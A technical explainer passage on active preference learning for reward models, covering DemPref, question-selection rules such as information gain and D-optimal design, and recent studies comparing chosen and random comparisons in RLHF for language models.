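### DemPref: a belief from demonstrations, then comparisons

The system with which people trained the robot arm is called DemPref. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the arm's distance from the goal and its height above the table, and it works like this:

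1. The person gives one or more demonstrations.
2. The learner uses them to form a belief about the weights, which gives each possible weighting a probability.
3. It chooses a comparison that should help to separate the weightings it still considers plausible.
4. The person answers, and the learner multiplies the probability of each weighting by the chance that a person with those weights would have given that answer. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.
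5. The learner returns to step 3 with the new belief.

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) develops the method further and adds a rule for stopping. The learner stops when no question is expected to provide enough information to justify the time or other burden of answering it.

In step 2, the probability of a weighting $w$ is proportional to

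$$\exp\big(\beta_D\, w \cdot \Phi\big)$$

where $\Phi$ contains the total of each feature over all the demonstrations and $\beta_D$ is the person's assumed reliability as a demonstrator. With $\beta_D = 0.02$, the value in most of the experiments, a weighting that gives the demonstrations 100 more points than another becomes about 7.4 times as likely. The expression leaves out the denominator of the choice formula, which adds up the alternatives the person passed over. This makes the belief easy to compute, but it loses some of the information in a demonstration.

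Palan and colleagues measured how many comparisons a demonstration saves in three simulated tasks, averaging over eight runs. They compared the learned weights with the true ones after each question.

| Task | 1 demonstration and | Comparisons alone, for the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Driving on a highway | 10 comparisons | 30 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 10 comparisons | 35 |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 10 comparisons | 20 |

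The first demonstration therefore replaced between 10 and 25 comparisons. Two more demonstrations clearly helped in the landing task, but in the driving task they helped only during the first ten comparisons. In the arm task, three demonstrations were worse than one, though still better than none. Palan and colleagues explain that good demonstrations are harder to produce in this task. Several poor ones can make the learner confident in the wrong weights, so it needs more comparisons to recover.

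They also developed a remedy for poor demonstrations. In the learner's first question, the person ranks the demonstration against two new attempts. The top-ranked option then carries over to the next question. In the driving task, 10 such questions did better than 25 ordinary comparisons when the demonstration was poor, and about as well as 20 when it was good. Part of this gain may come from ranking three options, which gives the learner more information than choosing between two.

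### Does it matter which comes first?

Bıyık and colleagues offer a proof that demonstrations should come before comparison questions if the learner will receive both. For a fixed set of demonstrations and answers, the total information is the same in any order. But a learner that has already seen the demonstrations can choose better questions, so it should gain at least as much information as one that asks its questions first.

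This argument is sound for a single question, but for a series it also requires that choosing the best next question each time produces a series at least as good as the one the learner would have asked without the demonstrations. The paper doesn't prove this, and says elsewhere that choosing questions this way has no theoretical guarantee. The proof also covers only demonstrations the learner has no control over. A learner that can request a demonstration in a particular situation, as in the coloured grids, may have good reason to delay the request.

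To test the order, Bıyık and colleagues simulated people with 100 randomly chosen reward functions in each of four tasks. In two versions, the learner received one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The demonstration came first in one of these, and in the other the researchers added it after the comparisons, checking the result after each question. A third version had no demonstration.

Putting the demonstration first was consistently better, but the difference was small. Omitting the demonstration made the results much worse, especially after only a few comparisons. The experiment used a single demonstration because the order made hardly any difference with more. The simulated demonstrator always gave the best attempt in a set of 500,000 possible comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show whether the order matters more when demonstrations are flawed.

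### Larger tasks and poor starts

DemPref estimates only a handful of weights. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) used the same order to train neural networks on nine video games, which they learned from the screen. The resulting policies beat imitation alone in seven of the games and played better than people in two, without access to the games' scores.

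Starting from demonstrations doesn't always reduce the number of comparisons needed. Bǎtrı̂neanu (2022) tested this in a bachelor's thesis, *Exploring the Synergy between Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Reinforcement Learning*, using simulated feedback on two simple control tasks. In the first, balancing a pole on a moving cart, training on 20 perfect demonstrations and 10 comparisons gave an average score of 425. With 1,400 comparisons and no demonstrations, the average was 208. But training on perfect demonstrations alone had already reached almost 500, so the 10 comparisons probably contributed nothing.

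When Bǎtrı̂neanu mixed random actions into the demonstrations, the advantage disappeared. Even training on 1,400 of these demonstrations and then 1,400 comparisons gave a score of only 108, about half the score from the comparisons alone. In the second task, swinging a pendulum upright, no combination beat 1,400 comparisons alone, even with perfect demonstrations.

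## How does a learner choose which comparison to ask for?

DemPref keeps a probability distribution over possible reward functions and updates it after every answer. To choose the next comparison, DemPref and similar systems score each pair in a pool of candidates by how useful the person's answer would be, then ask about the highest-scoring pair.

Ideally the learner would plan the whole series of questions in advance. Bıyık and colleagues note that this is NP-hard in general, meaning nobody knows a fast method for large problems. Learners therefore usually look only one question ahead.

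### Two questions by hand

Suppose Ruth's reward for a summary is its brevity times one weight plus its formality times another. The learner considers four pairs of weights equally likely, and the true ones are 3 for brevity and 1 for formality. It can ask Ruth to choose between:

- a brief, formal summary and a long, casual one (one point apart in each feature);
- a brief, casual summary and a long, formal one (also one point apart in each);
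- a formal summary and a casual one of the same length (two points apart in formality).

The table gives the chance that she picks the summary named first, according to the Bradley-Terry model, and the information gain from each question.

| Question | Weights (3, 1) | (3, −1) | (1, 3) | (−1, 3) | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief and formal, or long and casual | 98% | 88% | 98% | 88% | 0.03 |
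| Brief and casual, or long and formal | 88% | 98% | 12% | 2% | 0.67 |
| Formal or casual, same length | 88% | 12% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 0.54 |

The learner asks Ruth to choose between the brief, casual summary and the long, formal one, and she picks the brief one. The learner then multiplies the probability of each pair of weights by the chance that Ruth would give that answer if those weights were correct, and rescales the results to sum to 100%. The four probabilities become 44%, 49%, 6% and 1%.

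Brevity probably matters most to Ruth, but the learner has not yet determined whether she likes formality. Repeating the question would give 0.21 bits of information, while asking about formality alone would give 0.51, so the learner asks about formality. Ruth picks the formal summary, and the probability the learner assigns to the true weights rises to 75%.

A learner that drew its first question at random would gain 0.41 bits on average. If it asked Ruth to compare the brief, formal summary with the long, casual one, she would probably pick the brief one, and the probability of the true weights would rise only from 25% to 26%. If it then drew the question about formality and got the same answer, that probability would rise to only 31%.

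### Volume removal and its blind spot

Sadigh and colleagues proposed an earlier scoring rule, *volume removal*, in 2017. An answer $q$ multiplies the probability of each weighting $w$ by $P(q \mid w)$, the chance that a person with those weights would give that answer. Before rescaling, the probabilities then add up to less than 1. Their new total is $\bar P(q)$, the chance the learner gave to that answer beforehand, so the answer has removed $1 - \bar P(q)$. Averaging this over the possible answers gives the score:

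$$1 - \sum_q \bar P(q)^2$$

With two possible answers, the score is highest, at 0.5, when the learner considers them equally likely. This rule works well if people never make mistakes, because each answer then permanently removes half of the belief. But when answers are noisy, rescaling the belief can restore what they removed.

Suppose the learner shows Ruth two identical summaries. She picks each with probability one half, so her answer halves the probability of every weighting, and rescaling restores the original probabilities. The learner gains nothing, but the question still scores 0.5 under volume removal. Bıyık and colleagues prove that no question can score higher than one whose options are identical. In the example, the learner's second question, about formality, scores 0.4996, so a learner using volume removal would show Ruth two identical summaries instead.

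Near-duplicates score almost as well as exact duplicates, so excluding only exact duplicates doesn't solve the problem. Bıyık and colleagues describe a car learning how fast its owner wants to merge, between 20 and 30 mph. It could ask whether the owner prefers 24.9 or 25.1, which splits the range in half, but nobody could tell the difference. If people prefer whichever speed is closer to their ideal, asking about 21 and 29 also splits the range at 25 mph, and someone who wants to merge at 23 can answer easily.

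Information gain avoids this problem because it subtracts the person's own uncertainty, so identical options score zero. In practice, the learner draws $M$ weightings from its belief and computes

$$\text{gain} \approx \frac{1}{M} \sum_q \sum_w P(q \mid w) \log_2 \frac{P(q \mid w)}{\bar P(q)}$$

This takes about as much computing as volume removal. Volume removal has one theoretical advantage, which is that choosing one question at a time is guaranteed to remove nearly as much volume as planning ahead. But the guarantee applies to volume before rescaling, so it is a weak indication of how much the learner learns.

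### Three reasons for an uncertain answer

A learner may predict that Ruth is equally likely to pick either summary because it lacks information about what she wants. Or it may have that information but predict that she will make mistakes, for example because the summaries are long and she is in a hurry. The summaries may also be equally good, so she has no reason to prefer either.

Asking more questions can reduce the learner's uncertainty about which option is better, but it can't make the answers more reliable. If a rater picks the better of two summaries 60% of the time, repeating the question will eventually show which one is better, though each new answer will be as unreliable as the last. If the summaries are equally good, no number of answers will separate them, and the learner loses nothing by leaving them tied.

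For a question with two options, let $p$ be the chance of picking the first under one particular reward function, and $\bar p$ the average of $p$ over the learner's belief. Then

$$\bar p(1 - \bar p) = \operatorname{Var}(p) + \mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]$$

The variance measures the learner's ignorance, which is how much the plausible reward functions differ in their predictions. The other term on the right is the randomness that would remain if the learner knew the reward function, whether from Ruth's mistakes or from a tie. Volume removal scores a question by twice the left-hand side, so it counts both ignorance and randomness. When the learner first asks about the brief, casual summary and the long, formal one, 0.19 of the total of 0.25 is ignorance and 0.06 is randomness. For two identical summaries, the total is also 0.25, but all of it is randomness.

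An "about equal" button helps the learner tell ties from mistakes. It also makes the answer to a question with identical options more predictable, so volume removal no longer gives such questions the highest score. In simulations by Bıyık and colleagues, adding the button greatly improved volume removal, but learners using information gain still learned faster.

### Ensembles, optimal designs and Thompson sampling

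When the reward model is a neural network, the learner can't list every possible reward function. A common substitute is an *ensemble*, a set of networks trained on different random samples of the same answers. The learner asks about the pair for which their predicted preferences $p_1, \dots, p_M$ vary most:

$$\text{score} = \operatorname{Var}(p_1, \dots, p_M)$$

Christiano and colleagues chose the comparisons on which an ensemble of networks disagreed most. This disagreement estimates how much the learner still has to learn about a comparison. Two identical options score zero because every network predicts an even choice between them. The score misses mistakes that all the networks share, because they then agree.

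*D-optimal design* comes from the statistics of planning experiments. It adds up the Fisher information from all the questions so far in a matrix,

$$H = \sum_s p_s(1-p_s)\, z_s z_s^\top$$

where $z_s$ lists the differences in features between the two attempts in question $s$. The learner picks the pair that increases the determinant of $H$ most, because a larger determinant means a smaller region of plausible weights. A pair with feature differences $z$ multiplies the determinant by

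$$1 + p(1-p)\, z^\top H^{-1} z$$

Suppose the learner has collected 20 units of information about brevity and 2 about formality. If Ruth is about equally likely to pick either option, a pair that differs by one point in brevity multiplies the determinant by 1.0125, while one that differs by one point in formality multiplies it by 1.125. The learner therefore asks about formality. The related *G-optimal design* minimizes the largest uncertainty about any pair in the pool.

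A learner that uses *Thompson sampling* draws one reward function at random from its belief and acts as if it were the true one, so it doesn't need to score pairs. In *double Thompson sampling*, it draws two reward functions, finds the best attempt under each, and asks the person to compare those attempts. If they are the same, it draws again. Most of its questions are therefore about attempts that could be the best, and few are about two poor ones. The method is better suited to finding one good attempt than to learning an accurate reward function.

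### What theory promises

If every answer is correct and the learner can choose any pair, it can halve the range of possible values with each question. Narrowing a single weight between 0 and 1 to a range of width $\varepsilon$ then takes $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ questions, or 7 for a width of 0.01. Suppose instead that the learner picks pairs at random, and that the points where they split the range are spread evenly across it. After $n$ answers, the closest split on each side of the true weight is about $1/n$ away, so the same precision takes about 200 questions. With $d$ weights, the minimum is about $d\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ questions, and the learner can approach it only if the pool of available pairs always contains one that divides the remaining region roughly in half.

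The effect of noise depends on which questions Ruth gets wrong. If she gets 10% of all questions wrong, however close they are, the learner needs about twice as many questions because each answer carries at most 0.53 bits, but the number still grows only with $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$. But under the Bradley-Terry model, her answers become less reliable as the learner's cuts get closer to her true weight, so halving the error takes four times as many answers, even with the best questions. Active selection can't change that rate, but it can avoid asking about pairs whose answers the learner can already predict.

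Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, work out how much this can save when the learner has to predict the better option in every pair of a fixed pool. They point out that D-optimal and G-optimal designs consider how uncertain a reward gap is, but not whether the uncertainty matters. If the learner estimates a gap at 3, give or take 1, it already knows which option is better. If it estimates the gap at 0.2, give or take 0.5, it doesn't. Zhao and Jun's simpler method asks about the pair with the highest value of

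$$\text{margin of error} - |\text{estimated gap}|$$

which is −2 for the settled pair and 0.3 for the unsettled one.

In one of Zhao and Jun's examples, each pair depends on its own weight. Suppose there are $d = 10$ weights, nine equal to 1 and one equal to 0.1. A method based on G-optimal design spreads its comparisons almost evenly across the weights, so the number it needs grows as $d/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the smallest weight. Zhao and Jun's method stops using comparisons on the large weights early and needs about $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$. Without constants and logarithmic factors, that is 1,000 comparisons for the G-optimal method and 110 for theirs.

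Their second method works in rounds and comes with a guarantee for any pool in which no pair is exactly tied. The main term in the number of answers it needs, again up to logarithmic factors, is

$$\rho^* = \min_\lambda \max_z \frac{z^\top H_\lambda^{-1} z}{(z^\top w)^2}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of questions each pair receives, $H_\lambda$ is the average information per answer under those shares, and $w$ contains the true weights. The numerator is the variance in the estimate of a pair's reward gap, and the denominator is the square of the true gap. The guarantee is *instance-dependent*, meaning that its bound on the number of answers needed is lower for a pool with large gaps than for one with small gaps. Earlier guarantees for choosing comparisons in RLHF cover only the worst case.

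Zhao and Jun also prove that no equally reliable method can improve on this term by more than a constant factor. The constant grows with the largest reward gap in the pool, from about 2.8 for a gap of 3 to about 2,750 for a gap of 10. The guarantee also includes other terms. With ten weights, 100 pairs and a 5% chance of failure, the formula for the method's opening phase alone gives more than 2 million answers. In their simulations with 15 weights, Zhao and Jun used 75 answers for this phase instead.

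In those simulations, a simple rule called *uncertainty sampling*, which selects the pair with the smallest estimated gap, did much worse than any other method, including random selection. The pool contained 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones, and the hard ones all differed in nearly the same way. Uncertainty sampling mostly selected hard pairs, and the answers gave so little information about the other directions that many of the easy pairs remained uncertain. Zhao and Jun's method did best after both 10,048 and 20,000 simulated answers.

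Predicting which summary Ruth will pick in every pair is hard. If two summaries differ in reward by 0.01, she picks the better one 50.25% of the time, and finding out which one is better takes tens of thousands of answers. A learner that only has to write good summaries can ignore such a small difference.

### Learning only what affects the choice of policy

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that collects food for a person and can ask the person to rate a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn. The robot has time for only four moves, so only two routes could be best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, but one collects the apple and the other the corn. The robot therefore needs ratings for only the apple and the corn, instead of all four foods.

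Their method, IDRL, applies this idea in three steps:

1. The learner draws several reward functions from its belief and finds a good policy for each, as in Thompson sampling.
2. It picks the two policies, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, whose difference in total reward is most uncertain.
3. It asks the question expected to give the most information about that difference, $G(\pi_1) - G(\pi_2)$, where $G$ is a policy's average total reward.

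The learner could instead ask which policy is best, but it would then spend questions on choosing between policies that are almost equally good.

Lindner and colleagues tested IDRL with simulated answers. In two tasks, a robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal, and the learner could ask for 20 ratings of short clips. The table shows how much less reward the learner earned than a policy trained on the true reward function.

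| How the learner chose its questions | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the whole reward function | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL | 2.4 | 2.2 |

Choosing questions by information gain about the whole reward function did no better than choosing them at random. This method spread its questions along the entire corridor, while IDRL first asked about areas near the robot's starting position, then about areas further away as the robot learned to travel further. IDRL's estimate of the reward function wasn't necessarily more accurate overall, so it might do worse if the robot later had to work somewhere else.

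The method needs fewer answers but more computing time. It took about 40 hours on the corridor tasks, compared with two or three for the other methods. When the researchers computed the candidate policies only once, at the start, the shortfalls rose to 7.6 and 12, still smaller than with random selection.

In a simple driving task, IDRL was only slightly better than ordinary information gain. Across eight standard robot tasks, with a neural network as the reward model and 1,400 simulated comparisons, IDRL learned faster on average but did worse than random selection in a few.

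### Ten questions about recorded behaviour

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, pursue a similar aim when the learner can't try out new behaviour and has only a fixed set of recordings. They train an ensemble of reward models, then use each one to estimate the value $V$ of every recording, meaning the total reward it leads to. The learner asks about the two recordings, $A$ and $B$, for which two of these estimates differ most over how much better one recording is than the other:

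$$\big|\big(V_i(A) - V_j(A)\big) - \big(V_i(B) - V_j(B)\big)\big|$$

If one estimate gives $A$ and $B$ values of 5 and 4, and the other gives them 8 and 7, the score is zero. The two estimates give each recording a different value, but $A$ is better by 1 in both.

With ten comparisons per task, OPRIDE averaged 65.3 on ten robot-arm tasks, compared with 57.0 for IDRL and 30.4 for an earlier method that used ensemble disagreement about rewards. These methods also train the policy differently. In a separate test on seven tasks, Yang and colleagues changed only how their method chose questions. The reported scores average about 58 for random questions, 57 for ordinary disagreement and 83 for OPRIDE's rule. As in the corridor tasks, choosing questions to learn more about rewards in general was no better than choosing at random.

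The final score doesn't always reflect how much the learner gained from the answers. In an object-pushing task, a policy trained the same way but with every reward set to zero scored 57.5, almost as high as OPRIDE's 59.1, because it could learn a lot from the recordings alone. In a sweeping task, the policy trained with zero rewards scored 29.0 and OPRIDE scored 78.5, so the answers clearly mattered there.

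### What people found easier to answer

Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal in four simulated tasks, using 100 random reward functions in each. Learning was faster with information gain in all four. The simulated people also gave fewer wrong answers to the questions it selected, especially early on, when a wrong answer can worsen every later choice of question.

They then tested the two rules on real people. Fifteen participants judged a simulated car and a simulated robot that tossed objects into baskets, and twelve judged a real robot arm. In each task, a participant answered 15 questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced them. People rated the information-gain questions as significantly easier in all three tasks. They also reported fewer pairs that they couldn't tell apart, although this difference was significant only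 in the two simulated tasks.

At the end of the simulated tasks, participants saw the behaviour learned from each set of answers and significantly preferred the one learned with information gain. The study was small and compared only two active methods, so it doesn't show how many answers either would save over random questions. Bıyık and colleagues also cite later research suggesting that easy questions can make people think the robot hasn't understood what it has already learned.

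### Few features and cheap pairs

Conditions in most of these tests favoured active selection. Bıyık and colleagues chose the features in advance, between three and six for each task. The simulated people answered according to the formula the learner assumed. Candidate pairs were also easy to generate, and the researchers produced 500,000 beforehand.

Selecting comparisons carefully can work worse than picking them at random when the learner assumes the wrong features. Suppose Ruth cares about accuracy, but the learner's model includes only brevity and formality. The learner will choose pairs that help it work out how much she values those two, and may ask few questions that could reveal that accuracy is missing. Random pairs vary in more ways, so they are more likely to produce answers that the model can't explain.

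IDRL's neural-network version and OPRIDE don't need a short list of features, but they replace the exact belief with an approximation. They still work on narrow tasks, and finding another candidate pair takes little more than replaying recorded behaviour. A reward model for text is much larger. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for one built on LLaMA 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. After 500 comparisons, the matrix $H$ in D-optimal design would contain information about at most 500 of the 4,096 directions in which the weights can vary, so the learner would need further assumptions to score the next pair. A language model also has to write two replies for each new pair added to the pool.

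## Does choosing comparisons pay off with language models?

Two recent studies reached opposite results. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used fewer than 20,000 comparisons to train a language model that performed as well as one trained with ordinary RLHF on 200,000. Part of the reduction came from choosing which replies to compare. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that choosing replies had little or no benefit over comparing random ones and made each training cycle take 20 times as long.

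At a minute per comparison, 200,000 comparisons take about 3,300 hours and 20,000 take about 330. Much of the conflict arises because the two teams used different rules to choose their comparisons.

### A tenth of the comparisons

Asghari and colleagues simulated the person with a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a large Google model, and fitted to real human feedback. For each pair of replies, the simulator computed two rewards and chose a reply at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry model. The policy was Gemma, a much smaller model with 9 billion parameters. It answered up to 200,000 prompts, and the simulator made one comparison for each. The researchers used the same simulator to measure the policy's win rate against the starting model on 1,000 new prompts.

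They tested four algorithms:

- *Offline RLHF* collects all its comparisons on the starting model's replies, then fits a reward model and trains the policy.
- *Periodic RLHF* trains a new policy after every 25,600 comparisons and collects the next ones on that policy's replies.
- *Online RLHF* adjusts the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons.
- *Information-directed exploration* is online RLHF with a rule for choosing which two replies to compare.

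Under this rule, the policy generates 16 replies to each prompt, which gives 120 possible pairs. The learner requests feedback on the pair for which predictions differ most across an ensemble of 100 small networks, all attached to the same reward model. Each ensemble member adds the output of a trained network to that of a fixed random one, which helps keep the members' predictions different on unfamiliar replies. The ensemble adds less than 5% to the number of parameters.

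One prompt asked whether a remark about water in food was positive or negative. The ensemble's predictions differed least on the choice between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. They differed most on the choice between "positive" and "Neutral.", and a person's answer there would show the learner which reading is right.

Online training also needed protection against collapse. Earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then got much worse. In this kind of training, the learner changes the probability of a reply in proportion to $p - \tfrac{1}{2}$, where $p$ is the predicted chance that the person prefers it to another reply. If $p$ is 0.7, the learner pushes the better reply up by 0.2 and the worse one down by 0.2. Asghari and colleagues add a small positive number $\varepsilon$, which they call an *affirmative nudge*:

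$$p - \tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$$

With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05, the pushes become +0.25 and −0.15. The nudge prevented the collapse and worked better than learning more slowly or going back to an earlier version of the policy. A likely reason is that pushing a reply down doesn't determine which other replies become more likely, and some of those may be nonsense. With the nudge, the learner on balance raises the probability of replies it has seen.

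### Fresh replies or chosen pairs?

Online RLHF picks its two replies at random from the same 16, so the gap between its win-rate curve and that of information-directed exploration shows what choosing the pair adds. Asghari and colleagues describe this gain as very large, but online RLHF already did much better than offline RLHF. The tenfold reduction in comparisons combines both gains, so selection alone accounts for less than a factor of ten. For example, if online training had cut the number of comparisons by a factor of four, selection would have cut it by a further factor of 2.5.

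Online RLHF also differs from offline RLHF in ways other than its fresh replies. It has the nudge, and it trains the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 replies rather than on random pairs. Periodic RLHF is a cleaner test of fresh replies because it keeps the offline training method and changes only where the replies come from. It also beat offline RLHF, but it doesn't replace its policy until 25,600 comparisons, so its result can't explain any of the saving at 20,000.

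Using replies from the current policy helps because the comparisons then cover mistakes it still makes. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports a related test in which Llama-3-8B was trained on comparisons labelled by a reward model. After three rounds, the average reward was 0.21 when the current policy wrote both replies, and −2.63 when the previous policy wrote one and the starting model wrote the other. The win rates were much closer, at 92.5% and 91.7%, perhaps because both policies already beat the starting model almost every time.

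Choosing comparisons this way takes fewer answers but more rounds. With an update after every 64 comparisons, 20,000 comparisons take about 310 rounds, while offline RLHF needs one. The simulator returned answers immediately, but real labellers would have to finish each batch before the policy could generate the next.

A learner can also explore without choosing from a pool, by changing which replies it tends to write. DEPO, the method that *Data-dependent Exploration* introduces, adds a bonus to the DPO training formula. For a pair of replies with feature differences $z$, the bonus depends on

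$$\sqrt{z^\top V^{-1} z}$$

where $V$ adds up the feature differences in all earlier comparisons. This is large for a pair that differs in ways people have rarely judged, much as in D-optimal design.

The baselines were online DPO without a bonus and two methods with other bonuses, XPO and POPO. All of them learned from the same reward model for three rounds. The table shows win rates against the starting model.

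| Method | Prompts like those in training, round 2 | Round 3 | General prompts, round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 66.6% | 72.5% | 87.1% | 91.2% |
| XPO | 67.3% | 72.9% | 88.0% | 91.6% |
| POPO | 68.2% | 73.2% | 89.1% | 92.4% |
| DEPO | 68.9% | 74.1% | 89.5% | 92.8% |

If online DPO improved steadily between rounds, it would have needed about 2.4 rounds on the first set of prompts and 2.6 on the second to match DEPO's results after two. DEPO therefore needed roughly 16% to 23% fewer rounds, far less than a tenfold reduction. In a separate test on programming problems, where the labels came from running the code, DEPO solved 62.5% of the easy problems and online DPO solved 57.6%. On the hard problems, DEPO solved 9.7% and online DPO solved 8.7%.

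### The thousandfold projection

The simulator's preferences in the DeepMind study are probably too complex for the smaller policy to reproduce exactly, and Asghari and colleagues hope this makes the results more likely to carry over to people. But the simulator's random choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, which the learner also assumes, whereas real labellers get tired, share biases and disagree with one another. Because the simulator also judged the final policies, the results don't show whether people would prefer them.

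The researchers also built the offline baseline themselves and tuned all four algorithms by trial and error. A stronger baseline would shrink the gain. They write that they did not aim to give enough detail to reproduce the results, so an outside team would have to guess many of the settings. The earlier work they cite on active exploration reports savings of two to five times.

Their most striking figure is a projection. They fit each win-rate curve with the formula

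$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons and $a$ and $b$ are constants. The share of losses then falls by the same factor each time $n$ doubles, and $b$ sets how fast. From these fits, they project that information-directed exploration with one million comparisons would match offline RLHF with one billion, a gain of 1,000 times.

The data stop at 200,000 comparisons, so the offline curve has to hold for 5,000 times as many. Over that range, a small error in $b$ changes the estimated gain a lot. Gains of 10 at 20,000 comparisons and 1,000 at one million imply that $b$ is about 2.2 times as large for the new algorithm as for the old one. If it were 1.8 times as large, with the same gain at 20,000, the gain at one million would be about 230.

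### Where random pairs did as well

Oh and colleagues studied online DPO, which trains the policy on comparisons of its own latest replies. They used four models with up to 7 billion parameters and three tasks: avoiding harmful replies, being helpful and following instructions. The judges were all programs. They ranged from DeBERTa, a small and fairly weak reward model, through the stronger Skywork and the safety-focused Beaver, to three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.

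The study tested a single selection rule. The rule first keeps the prompts for which the policy is least certain what to write, then selects the pairs of replies to those prompts with the largest gap in *implicit reward*, which DPO calculates from how much the policy has raised or lowered the probability of each reply. These are some of the win rates against the starting model, averaged over three runs.

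| Task and judge | Model | Random pairs | Chosen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| Instructions, GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness, Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | 77.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmlessness, Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9% | 61.5% |
| Harmlessness, Beaver | Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% |

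Random pairs had the higher average in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, model and judge, including all six with GPT-5 judges.

A high win rate didn't always mean a better model. In one run with Gemma-2B and Beaver, the policy's replies averaged 206 characters at first, but by step 500 all 16 sampled replies were empty. The judge still gave the policy a win rate above 70%, so the researchers also checked accuracy on seven standard benchmarks.

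On these benchmarks, selection helped most clearly with Gemma-2B on the harmlessness task. With Beaver as the judge, accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 points after training on random pairs and rose by 0.1 after training on chosen ones. Oh and colleagues suggest that selection can prevent collapse in fragile models. But the spread between runs is what we would expect if only one of the three random runs had collapsed. If a third of runs collapsed regardless of how the pairs were picked, all three runs with chosen pairs would still avoid collapse 30% of the time. The pattern also reversed when Llama-3.2-3B was trained on DeBERTa's labels to follow instructions. Accuracy fell by 9.4 points with chosen pairs and rose by 1.1 with random ones.

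A cycle of asking and updating took 181 seconds with selection, 20.2 times as long as the 9 seconds it took without. This slowdown matters a lot when a program supplies the labels, but it would matter less with human labellers. If a cycle contained 64 comparisons and each took a minute, the labellers would spend 64 minutes on it, and selection would add less than three minutes of computing. Selection would then save time overall if it reduced the number of comparisons by even 5%, but most of these tests showed no sign of a reduction.

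### Gaps the policy has already learned

The DPO formula suggests why this rule did badly. Let $m$ be the gap in implicit reward between two replies. If the judge prefers the reply that the policy already favours, the size of the update is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{m}}$$

This factor is 0.5 for a gap of 0 and 0.047 for a gap of 3. So when the policy is right about a pair with a gap of 3, it learns about a tenth as much as from a pair on which it has no opinion. If it is wrong, the factor is 0.95 and the answer is very useful. The rule therefore works well only while the policy makes many confident mistakes.

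In *ActiveDPO*, Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025) saw signs of this when they tested a similar rule proposed by Muldrew and others. The rule did well on Gemma-2B, but on Llama-2-7B it did well only in the first round and ended up worse than random selection. Lin and colleagues explain that a large predicted gap is often wrong early in training, and later mostly marks pairs the model already ranks correctly.

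Their own rule selects unfamiliar pairs instead. It scores each pair by how training on the answer would change the model's weights, with higher scores for changes unlike those from earlier comparisons. The score has the form $z^\top V^{-1} z$, with these changes in place of features. A language model has too many weights to do this directly, so the researchers compute the changes for a small LoRA adapter and compress them to 8,192 numbers per pair. They also rescale each change to the same size so that reply length has less influence on which pairs are chosen.

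Lin and colleagues tested the rule on three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, on summaries of Reddit posts and on long answers to questions. In each round, the model wrote three replies to each of 1,000 prompts, and the learner chose 50 of the 3,000 resulting pairs. Publicly available reward models provided the labels and the final scores. The new rule generally gave higher average rewards than random selection, Muldrew's rule and APO, which assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features. The comparison with APO is less fair than the others because APO didn't get fresh replies from the updated model.

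On Llama-2-7B, the largest model tested, the advantage had nearly disappeared in one task by the last round. Lin and colleagues expect selection rules to perform alike when labels are very noisy, and they say the differences also tend to be smaller for larger models.

Another of their experiments suggests that comparisons chosen for one model may not suit another. They trained two copies of Gemma-2B on different demonstrations, then trained each copy on three sets of comparisons. The set that gave one copy its highest win rate gave the other its lowest.

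### Near-ties or large gaps?

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a comparison gives the most information about a reward function when the two replies are almost equally likely to be preferred, provided the differences in their features are held fixed. But *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing a good reply with one that is clearly worse.

Suppose an ensemble predicts Ruth's rewards for three summaries as 2.0 ± 0.5 for A, 1.8 ± 0.2 for B and −1.0 ± 1.0 for C. Four rules would choose between them as follows:

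- *InfoMax* asks about the pair whose answer is most uncertain. It picks A and B, because the chance that Ruth prefers A could be anywhere from 38% to 71%. For A and C, the range is only 82% to 99%.
- *Double Thompson sampling* also compares A with B, since C can't be the best under either reward function it draws.
- *DeltaUCB* looks for the largest gap that is still possible. It picks A and C, which could be 4.5 points apart.
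- *Double reverse Thompson sampling*, or DRTS, takes the best summary under one drawn reward function and the worst under another. It compares A or B with C.

Melikidze and colleagues tested these rules on about 60,000 prompts. Thirty models, ranging from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, wrote replies to each prompt, and each rule picked two. Qwen 3 235B, a large language model, labeled the pairs. The researchers then used each set of comparisons to train an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, to fit a reward model.

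The table shows the improvement over the starting model in percentage points. The policy column averages four benchmarks, and the other column uses RewardBench 2, which tests whether a reward model gives better replies higher scores. Melikidze and colleagues treat as noise any difference below 0.8 points for policies or 2 points for reward models.

| Selection rule | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
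| Random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
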